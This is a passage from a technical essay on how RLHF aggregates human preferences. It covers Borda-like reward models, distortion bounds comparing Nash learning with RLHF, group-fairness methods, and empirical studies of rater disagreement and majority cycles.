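| Second version of the linear program | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The ordinary linear fit reversed only about one in 45 unanimous preferences among real people, but it was far more likely to override a split majority. The linear program did much better on both counts, although these figures cover the same pairs that the methods were fitted to. With 768 weights to adjust, a method can fit 2,000 statements well and still score new ones poorly.

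These rates may not carry over to a large reward model. The experiment kept the features fixed, whereas developers usually train the whole network, which can learn features that separate responses it would otherwise confuse. This could make reversals rarer on the training data. On the other hand, real datasets cover far more responses than this one, and InstructGPT's covered more than 130,000.

A large reward model could reverse a unanimous preference because it saw too few similar examples or because training stopped before it reached the best fit, so a reversal alone doesn't show that the budget mechanism is responsible. More data or longer training could fix those errors, but in the detail and warmth example the reversal remains even at the best fit.

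## How much welfare comparisons can secure

Even a perfectly fitted reward model can't recover information that the picks don't contain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that judge the same two responses. Everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better by 1 on average. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A is better by 1 on average. If raters always pick the response they value more, both populations split evenly. Any method that always returns the same ranking for the same data must therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

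Even when raters' picks are noisy, comparison data may not be enough to determine which option has the higher average utility. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, and that 20% of raters assign B a utility 4 higher than A's while the other 80% assign A a utility 0.49 higher than B's. The first group picks B 98% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time, so picks are evenly split overall, but B's average utility is 0.41 higher. Swapping A and B gives another population with the same even split, in which A's average utility is 0.41 higher. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist whenever the chance of a pick isn't a linear function of the utility gap.

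### What noisy picks reveal

Noise does reveal something about how strongly people feel, because raters waver more when they care less. In the Pell Grant example, the grant information is worth 10 to each low-income student, and leaving it out is worth 1 to each high-income student. Divide these numbers by 10, so that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that a student picks A over B with probability

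σ(s × (u(A) − u(B))).

The number s measures how sharply raters distinguish between responses. A rater who picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99% of the time has s = log 99, or about 4.6.

At that value, high-income students pick the response without the grant only 61% of the time, while low-income students pick the one with the grant 99% of the time. The response with the grant has the higher average utility, and it wins with 50.8% of the picks. At s = 10, high-income students pick against the grant 73% of the time, so its share falls to about 42% and it loses. More consistent raters produce a worse result here because their picks reveal less about how much they care.

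In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure such losses by distortion, a concept from voting theory. They divide the highest average utility that any response could give by the average utility that the rule delivers. Omitting the grant gives 0.08 instead of 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, with unlimited comparisons. (The researchers write β for the number s. It has nothing to do with the β that sets the penalty for leaving the starting policy.)

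Their main results use the quantity

F(s) = (s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

which is close to s/2 when s is large. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below F(s). Nash learning, which produces a maximal lottery, achieves exactly F(s). RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting policy always gives the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most F(s)², and for large s it is at least about s.

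| s | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning (the best possible guarantee) | RLHF without a penalty: worst case lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 and 25.0 |

At s = 4.6, Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. RLHF is guaranteed to achieve only 18%, and in some populations it achieves at most about 32%.

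None of these figures depends on the number of responses. Without noise, however, even the best randomised rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, and the Borda count's distortion has no finite bound.

### Where the bounds come from

The lower bound comes from a population whose picks contain no information. Suppose s is 4.6 and 10.5% of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 89.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, because a few raters with strong preferences balance many with weak ones. A's average utility is 0.105 and every other response's is 0.045, a ratio of 2.33. The data would look the same if any other response took A's place, so with many responses no rule can do much better than guessing. The ratio rises to F(s) as the majority's preferences get weaker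 and the minority shrinks to keep the split even.

The upper bounds come from replacing the logistic curve with straight lines. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, the curve's height above 1/2 is at most s/4 times the gap, which is its tangent at zero, and at least σ(s) − 1/2 times the gap, which is the line joining its ends. Averaging over raters gives

P(A, B) − 1/2 ≤ (s/4) × average utility of A − (σ(s) − 1/2) × average utility of B.

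At s = 4.6 the two slopes are 1.15 and 0.49, and their ratio is F(s).

Nash learning's policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Putting these two policies into the inequality makes its left side at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most F(s) times that of Nash learning's policy. The Borda winner might lose a direct comparison with the best response, so the proof can only compare them through their results against the sampled responses. This requires using the inequality twice, which gives a factor of F(s)².

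RLHF really can do worse than Nash learning. The following population, again with s = 4.6, adapts the construction behind RLHF's lower bound.

| Raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Average | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.020 |

Suppose B makes up 99% of the sampled responses, with A and C sharing the rest. The Borda scores then depend almost entirely on results against B, which A beats with 50.01% of the picks and C with 50.09%. C gets the highest reward, although A is worth three times as much on average. A also beats C, so Nash learning would choose A. (With margins this small, an enormous number of comparisons would be needed to see any of this.)

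### When the policy must stay near its starting point

The gap between the methods becomes much larger when the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is limited. Distortion is then measured against the best policy within that limit. Nash learning still guarantees a distortion of at most F(s) for any starting policy and any limit, because the proof works for any convex set of allowed policies, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s.

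With s = 4.6 again, suppose 98.5% of raters value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 1.5% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. C makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data, but the starting policy almost never produces C and splits its answers between A and B. A beats B in 60% of direct comparisons, but the data contain hardly any of these. A and B are nearly always compared with C. B beats C 2.5% of the time, because of the 1.5% of raters who favor it, and A beats C 2.3% of the time, so B gets the higher reward.

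If the limit lets the policy choose freely between A and B but rules out much use of C, RLHF shifts to B. The average utility is then 0.015, whereas A would have given 0.099. That ratio of 6.6 exceeds the ceiling of 5.50 that applies when the policy can move freely.

The example depends on the comparison data being nothing like the starting policy's own answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* left open what happens when the two match. A 2026 result by Kazusato Oko and colleagues partly answers this, according to Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. It shows that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to s if both responses in each pair come independently from the starting policy and the developer clips extreme rewards before training the policy. That matches Nash learning up to a constant factor. It suggests that the exponential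 result is mainly a warning about training on comparisons of another system's responses.

If the developer chooses pairs in a correlated way, so that some responses are mostly compared with particular others, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any value of s. Nash learning keeps its guarantee as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between anonymous AI models. It gives new and highly ranked models extra comparisons, so the bounds that assume independent pairs don't apply to it.

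Developers normally penalize distance from the starting policy instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Nash learning's guarantee still holds, but only against policies that are no further from the starting policy than the trained policy is. If the penalty were so strong that the policy never moved, the guarantee would still hold, because the only competitor would be the starting policy itself. The guarantee therefore doesn't help developers decide how strong the penalty should be.

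### Guarantees for groups

Some members of a population can fare poorly even when the average result is good. Brodkey and colleagues consider a chatbot that knows which groups a user belongs to and can answer accordingly. The groups may overlap, but the developer must name them in advance. Each group's benchmark is the best single distribution over responses for that group.

If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning separately on each. This fails when groups overlap, because a user who belongs to three groups can get only one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group could require 2^K separate problems for K groups, each with very little data.

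The method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, keeps one distribution over responses for each group. It serves each user a weighted mixture of the distributions for that user's groups, then uses the user's single comparison to update all of those distributions. A group's distribution gains weight when it would have beaten the mixture. With enough data, distortion is at most about F(s) for every group simultaneously. The number of users required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

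No method can improve on F(s) if group membership reveals nothing about preferences. When members do want similar things, the guarantee is much better. With unlimited data, a group's average utility is at least

best − (F(s) − 1) × shortfall,

where "best" is the average utility from the group's best single distribution, and the shortfall is how much more its members would get, on average, from their individual favourites. Suppose a group's best distribution is worth 0.85 on average and individual favourites would be worth 0.90. At s = 4.6 the group gets at least 0.78, whereas the general bound only guarantees 0.36.

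The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, expertise and working from home. They turned each person's ratings into a single simulated comparison for training, and measured the outcome using the ratings of people left out of training. They repeated the test with six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over many runs, when raters always pick the option they rate higher.

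| Method | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The gains over ordinary Nash learning persisted with noisy picks. At s = 4, worst-group distortion was 1.09 for the coffees, compared with 1.27 under ordinary Nash learning, and 1.06 for the answers, compared with 1.32.

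In the coffee test, training one policy for everybody raised average utility but left the worst-off group further from its benchmark than serving coffees at random did. This illustrates why a population average may not be enough. It is less clear how much grouping would help elsewhere, because the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, and the second test involved no human ratings.

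### Asking each rater for more

With only one comparison per rater, a developer can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. This is a problem for objectives other than average utility too. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response scores higher on an egalitarian objective, such as the product of people's utilities, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer can't apply such an objective without knowing how utilities vary between people.

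Linking several answers from the same rater supplies some of this information, just as it can separate disagreement from random error. The number of answers needed depends on what else the developer can assume. In the example with utility gaps of 4 and 0.49, two independent answers from each rater about the same pair show that raters differ, because the answers match 62% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent raters. They don't show whether A or B is better on average, because swapping A and B throughout the population gives the same 62%. Three answers can show this, because all three favour B in 23% of cases when B is better on average and in 19% when A is. But people remember their answers, so repeated answers to the same question are unlikely to be independent.

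Assumptions about the structure of raters' utilities can reduce the number of comparisons needed from each rater. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues and, separately, Ge and colleagues studied raters whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. Under further mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types, whether raters are noisy or perfectly consistent. The developer could then optimise any welfare objective, including egalitarian ones.

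Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can also help. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions on how utilities arise, such choices identify the distribution of utilities almost completely. They would also distinguish the two electorates with identical pairwise data from an earlier section, because raters in one would choose B and C, while raters in the other would choose A and C. Response times might also help, since raters may take longer to choose between responses they value almost equally.

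A slight change to the population behind the lower bound makes response A lose narrowly to every other response while still having by far the highest average utility. A rule could use linked comparisons to find A, but it would then choose a response that loses every majority vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that any rule that almost never chooses such a response has a distortion of at least F(s), however many comparisons each rater makes. So a developer has to decide whether a small group's strong preference should ever override every majority.

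### Whether distortion is the right test

Distortion is useful for comparing rules before anyone has data, but it is a poor forecast. The worst cases depend on near-perfect ties and on a minority of exactly the right size. In the coffee test, where raters never wavered, the theory gives no finite bound, yet ordinary Nash learning had a worst-group distortion of only 1.28. (Random coffees managed 1.12, so there wasn't much to lose in the first place.)

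The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. In the lower-bound example, average utilities of 0.105 and 0.045 give a ratio of 2.33. Adding 1 to every rater's utility for every response would leave their choices unchanged but lower the ratio to 1.06. Ratios make sense if zero utility means that a response is worthless, but much less sense if responses can do harm, because the average can then be zero or negative.

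A bigger problem in practice may be the assumption that all raters share the same s. The bounds treat inconsistent answers as a sign of weak preference. A tired contractor with strong views may answer as inconsistently as a careful one who is nearly indifferent, and the theory would give both the same small influence. If low-income students in the Pell Grant example also answered more carelessly, the grant's narrow lead would disappear. Adding up utilities avoids Arrow's theorem only if they share a common scale, and here that scale comes from an assumption about how consistently people choose.

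Average utility is only one standard. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call a high average necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population, and they leave measures of fairness to future work. Even its necessity is debatable, since someone who gives priority to the worst-off might accept a lower average. The more modest case for reporting distortion is that a developer who says the system serves its users well on average is making a claim about utilities. Pairwise comparisons alone support that claim only up to a factor that depends on how the raters choose.

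## Experiments on reward models and recorded preferences

The theorems so far describe ideal fits and worst cases. Experiments can show whether a trained reward model follows the Borda order, and how often another voting rule would change the outcome for realistic preferences.

### A reward model fitted to two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their Borda theorem in 2023, first on synthetic data. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Every rater valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. For an option a of 0.8 or more, half the raters valued it at 2a and the other half at 0. The average utility of each option therefore equals its number, so option 1 has the highest average. But half the raters put option 1 at the bottom, so its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's. Options just below 0.8 score about 0.9.

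The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores and differed from average utility, as the theorem predicts. The experiment tested the theorem under conditions close to its assumptions.

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small language model by current standards, as a reward model on the Anthropic dataset that combines judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. A reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt in the original data, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to get a harmful answer. To hide the criterion, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its raters.

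They then scored 187 pairs of existing responses to requests for harmful content, each pair with one safe and one unsafe response. They also checked how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which of two responses was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Unsafe response scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
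| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the unsafe response higher in a quarter of the pairs. Training on the harmlessness labels alone nearly eliminated the problem, but that model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response.

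The result shows that mixing unrecorded criteria has a drawback, but it is weaker evidence about Borda scoring in particular. The two criteria usually conflict on pairs like these, so the labels would split roughly evenly, and almost any compromise between the criteria would sometimes favour the unsafe response. To test the Borda rule specifically, an experiment would need responses that another rule ranks differently.

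### Scores that record disagreement

The last four rows of the table use distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced to detect hidden context. In this method, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. The range is meant to show how the response's value varies with the hidden context.

In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The loss for each comparison is

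−log Φ[(μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²)],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If raters keep splitting over a response whatever its opponent, the reward model can fit their picks by giving the response a large s, which pulls the predicted shares towards 50%. The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

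The method also measures, for the whole dataset, the fraction of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. With the bell-curve version, this fraction was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combined data. A developer could notice from the low figure for the combined data that something was missing from the data, without knowing what, though careless rating would also lower the figure.

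The risk-averse variant ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. Suppose an unsafe response has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unsafe response has the higher mean, but the safe one ranks higher because its 1st percentile is −0.7, compared with −2.5 for the unsafe response.

With risk-averse ranking, the ten-level distributional model rated the unsafe response higher in 25 of 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard pooled model. Agreement on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The improvement came entirely from risk aversion, since both distributional models did slightly worse than the standard one when the researchers ranked responses by mean score.

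Risk aversion makes sense when a divisive response is likely to be dangerous, but it is less attractive as a general way to settle disputes. In the Pell Grant example, the low-end score for mentioning the grant comes from the high-income students, who find the mention a slight nuisance, so the risk-averse rule leaves the grant out, as Borda scoring does.

### How often the rules pick different winners

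*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) offers the most direct measurement on chatbot responses. It compared ways of choosing the best response from a set of 64, using a preference model to predict the result of each pairwise contest. In 73.8% of the sets, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner, so Borda scoring and a maximal lottery choose the same response. In the other 26.2%, either a different response beat all the others or none did.

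The rules usually agreed. If rankings were random, 64 responses would rarely include a Condorcet winner, and the rules would agree far less often. But the contests came from a trained preference model rather than from people, and training may remove some of the cycles in real raters' judgments.

Voting rules also agreed in other comparisons where the options differed clearly. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared five versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other four learned from different selections or weightings of raters. The choice of raters affected the outcome, but Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley-Terry and a related statistical model all ranked the five versions in the same order.

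*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had language models choose between patients for a transplant and ranked eight patient profiles separately for each model. Each ranking therefore combined one model's sometimes conflicting choices rather than the preferences of different people. Ranking by overall win rate, which is essentially a Borda score, gave the same order as the Kemeny rule for five of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but a different order for at least three others. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, win rates implied that age mattered more than drinking habits, while the Kemeny ranking implied the opposite.

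None of these results shows which rule is better. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) comes closer. It had language models rank one another's answers, combined the rankings under several rules, including Kemeny, Borda and Copeland, and compared the results with human rankings. The Kemeny rule matched the human rankings best and most consistently. This is a reason to prefer it when the judges are noisy and the human ranking is the target, but not when the humans themselves disagree.

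An and colleagues found larger differences between the Bradley-Terry fit and the Kemeny ranking in their synthetic tests. However, three of the four kinds of preference they generated came from a single set of utilities. If choices depend only on utility gaps, Borda and Kemeny should agree in those cases given enough data, so part of the difference probably comes from sampling or incomplete training rather than the voting rule.

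### Voting over individual reward models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the pooled reward model with an explicit vote. Each rater has an individual reward model, which combines a few shared reward functions using that rater's own weights. When a user asks a question, the language model drafts several responses. A "jury" of individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one to show the user. To keep up with changing values, the developer periodically recruits new raters and estimates only their weights.

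Each juror supplies a full ranking, so the developer can use voting rules that can't be applied to pooled picks. The demonstration compared plurality, instant-runoff voting, Borda and Copeland. It used simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral values such as care, equality and authority. Weights estimated from each rater's simulated comparisons ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the true weights.

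For each of three questions, the experiment drew 200 juries of 30 from each century and 200 mixed juries. The table gives the number of the response that won most often.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (Borda: 1) | 4 | 6 |
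| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 (Borda and Copeland: 4) | 3 | 3 |

All four rules agreed in seven of the nine cases with jurors from one century, but in only one of the three cases with mixed juries. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter more when raters are more varied, although three questions are far too few to establish this.

In both cases where the voting rules disagreed on a mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite. The simulated sixteenth-century jurors had the most similar rankings, so they probably concentrated their first-place votes while the others split theirs. Borda and Copeland chose the favourite of the twentieth-century jury, whose values lay between those of the other two juries.

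Borda and Copeland picked the same response in 11 of the 12 cases. In the twelfth, Copeland's most frequent winner came first in only 51% of the juries. A developer with pooled comparisons can easily switch from Borda to Copeland, but in this experiment the switch would have changed very little. The larger differences came from rules that need each rater's full ranking.

The winner also depended on which jurors were chosen. On the marriage question, the response that won the instant-runoff vote most often did so in only 41% of the mixed juries. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* presents the experiment as an illustration that can't support general conclusions, which is right because both the raters and the features of the responses were hand-made.

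### What a rule costs, and who pays

Knowing how often the winner changes doesn't tell us how much anyone loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures this on four sets of human choices:

- choices between two patients who need a kidney, described by features such as years spent waiting
- choices by 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme about which organisation should receive a donation
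- judgments of language model responses by 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries
- answers to trolley problems in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom to save in an unavoidable accident.

The researchers estimated each person's weights on a list of features from that person's own choices. They then calculated the outcomes of four rules on the same queries: maximizing total utility, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship, and maximizing total utility subject to a minimum for each person.

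On these data, random dictatorship lost far less welfare than it can in the worst case. Welfare here means improvement over a coin toss, so each loss can be converted into the rate at which the rule picks the option with the higher total utility, with each choice weighted by how much is at stake. For example, a loss of 15.7% corresponds to a weighted rate of about 92%.

| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Implied chance of picking the better option | Held-out choices the fitted preferences predicted |
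|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 92% | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 87% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | about 85% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 79% | 60.1% |

The losses were smaller where majorities were more lopsided. Wojtowicz and colleagues also point out that people in the kidney and food data mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed only in strength, while many people in the other two datasets wanted opposite things. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rule lost more on food distribution than on language model responses. People who all favour both poorer and closer recipients can still disagree when the poorer recipient is further away.

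These percentages don't directly measure the loss from pooled RLHF, which matches a random dictatorship only in the limit described earlier. The two still differed in the data when the researchers made the simulated choices very decisive. In that setting, welfare varied least between people under the random dictatorship. RLHF had the next-lowest variation, but it was much higher.

For the language model responses, all three rules without a minimum, even the one that maximises total utility, left some raters worse off than coin tosses would have. Adding a minimum for each person removed this harm by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Raising the minimum lowered the average, mostly because protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences made the result worse for almost everyone else. Whether this trade-off is fair is a moral question, but a developer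 using pooled comparisons would not see the trade-off, because calculating it requires knowing which rater made each choice.

The figures depend on how accurately the preferences were estimated, and for kidneys the estimates are quite good. People contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated questions, so no model of an individual could predict more than about 93% of those answers. The fitted preferences predicted 90%. Allowing for diminishing returns to each feature changed the welfare results by only about 1%.

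The trolley figure is much less reliable. In a sample of 200 participants, the fitted preferences had an average log loss of 1.0 on held-out choices, worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a 50% chance, so the estimates were badly overconfident. Random errors in the estimated preferences make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% loss is probably too high.

All these results come from calculations on choices between two given options. The researchers didn't train a chatbot under each rule, and a chatbot that can write anything has more ways to please or offend people.

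### Lotteries that protect language groups

A rule can also do well on pooled votes but poorly for one group. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), using votes between existing AI models. Their main dataset, from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), had about 37,000 votes from 2025 on 23 models, which they grouped by the language of the prompt. English accounted for 71% of the votes, and Polish, Russian and Chinese made up the rest.

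The maximal lottery on the pooled votes put all its probability on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model beat it overall. But it did less well in some languages. The researchers therefore proposed a robust lottery, which chooses the distribution p over models with the best worst case when the mix of groups can change:

max over p, min over w, min over q of Σ p(A) × q(B) × m_w(A, B).

Here w is a set of group weights, and m_w(A, B) is the margin of A over B under those weights. The researcher decides how far w may move from the mix of groups in the data. Keeping w fixed at that mix gives the ordinary maximal lottery, while letting it move freely means the lottery has to do well in every group.

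In that case the probability was spread over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held out from the calculation, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. It was also more stable, as its win rates on the original and held-out votes differed by about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 for the ordinary lottery. Worst-group win rates also improved in HUMAINE, a dataset of votes with demographic information, when the researchers grouped raters by ethnicity.

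The evidence that language groups disagree about particular pairs of models is weak. For the five most disputed pairs, two randomly chosen votes came from groups with opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time, where 50% is the maximum. But these were the most extreme of 253 pairs, and some groups had very few votes. For example, the claim that Chinese-language users preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 is based on five votes. If 60% of those users actually preferred Opus 4, a sample of five would still show a majority for Gemini 32% of the time. The held-out win rates are better evidence because they combine many pairs, although the held-out Chinese votes average only about two per pair.

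A robust lottery is most useful when the developer doesn't know which group a user belongs to. Prompt language is easy to detect, so a developer could pick the best model for each language instead of assigning each user one of the four at random. Ethnicity is a more realistic case, since a developer usually wouldn't know it and might have good reasons not to ask.

### Tests that train a policy

Most of these studies apply rules to fixed responses, existing models or estimated preferences. The effect on a trained policy could be larger or smaller, depending on how much training changes the policy.

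The clearest policy experiment is the three-colour comparison of RLHF and Nash learning described earlier. The researchers chose its preferences so that the two methods would give different results, so it shows that the rule can matter but not how often it does. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* tested Nash learning on ordinary prompts with a policy of 0.6 billion parameters. Training improved the policy, but using the same preference model to pick from 64 responses generated before training worked better. At that scale, the quality of the optimisation may matter more than the choice of rule.

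The policies in the experiments covered here had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems. A more informative test would train the same large policy several times on judgments from one set of identified raters, changing only the aggregation rule, and then ask those raters to compare the resulting policies' outputs.

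## Rater disagreement and aggregation in deployed systems

Most large preference datasets can't show how often raters disagree, because only one person judged each comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt and no record of which rater made each choice. The evidence on disagreement comes from smaller datasets in which several people judged the same responses.

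### How often raters disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously come with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divergent if raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

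A newer dataset shows similar disagreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. Their average agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the divergent pairs to find out why raters disagreed, and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. The most common was length, found in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading for 20% and 22%. Errors in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste instead of rater error. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the raters,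 so they may have counted differences in length that didn't affect anyone's choice.

Raters who disagree about the best response may still accept the same ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three raters each. On 79% of the prompts, at least two raters accepted more than one response. Counting acceptances, as in approval voting, can also change how responses rank. In one comparison, response A came first when only the top response on each prompt counted, but B came first when every widely accepted response counted.

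Which response wins also depends on whom the developer hires. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was internally unanimous. The expert labels were not a gold standard, since the two experts assigned to a pair gave different labels half the time (counting a tie as a label). Both groups still produced the same ranking of the six AI models behind the responses, because most of the reversals cancelled out. A reward model benefits less from this cancelling because it learns from the individual pairs.

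For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated replies from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same pair. The ranking of models changed depending on who was asked. One Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa, while Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among those in the United States. The US sample as a whole tended to rate a model chosen by an all-male group lower than one chosen by a representative group of the same size.

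The best-liked model in the US sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others drawn at random. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. There may still have been a Condorcet winner, because a model can beat every rival head to head even if fewer than half of raters rank it first.

Disagreement can also stay hidden when raters aren't shown the responses they would prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using responses chosen to express contrasting values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models they tested were much more uniform, and their English answers nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from a model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards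 security.

Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. Since a response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, this change would affect the fitted ranking as well as the range of views in the data.

### Whether majorities form cycles

Data on majority cycles are scarce. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. Khalaf and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* among their evidence that preferences over AI output are often intransitive, but that study measured disagreement among raters, which can occur without a cycle.

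The closest measurement concerns images. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five professional designers rank four AI-generated designs per prompt on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The majorities formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and on about 12% overall. Random rankings would give 21%. The researchers made the same calculation for panels of five drawn from other datasets:

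| What people ranked | Panels with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Photo-style AI images | 6% |
| Sushi | 11% |
| Films | 15% |
| Anything, at random | 21% |

Some of these cycles probably arose by chance in small panels and would disappear with more raters. The low rates are also not enough to support Zhu and colleagues' inference that the designers didn't belong to rival factions. Two camps with exactly opposite rankings produce no cycle, because the larger camp wins every contest.

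No published count from human raters seems to exist for text responses, although the data needed to make one are available. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which about 17 people per prompt ranked the same four responses.

In political elections, cycles that leave no overall winner are very rare. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only 74% of 22,309 online polls had one, perhaps partly because small polls often end in ties. These figures are a weak guide to reward models because elections have far fewer options than RLHF.

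### How developers combine human judgments

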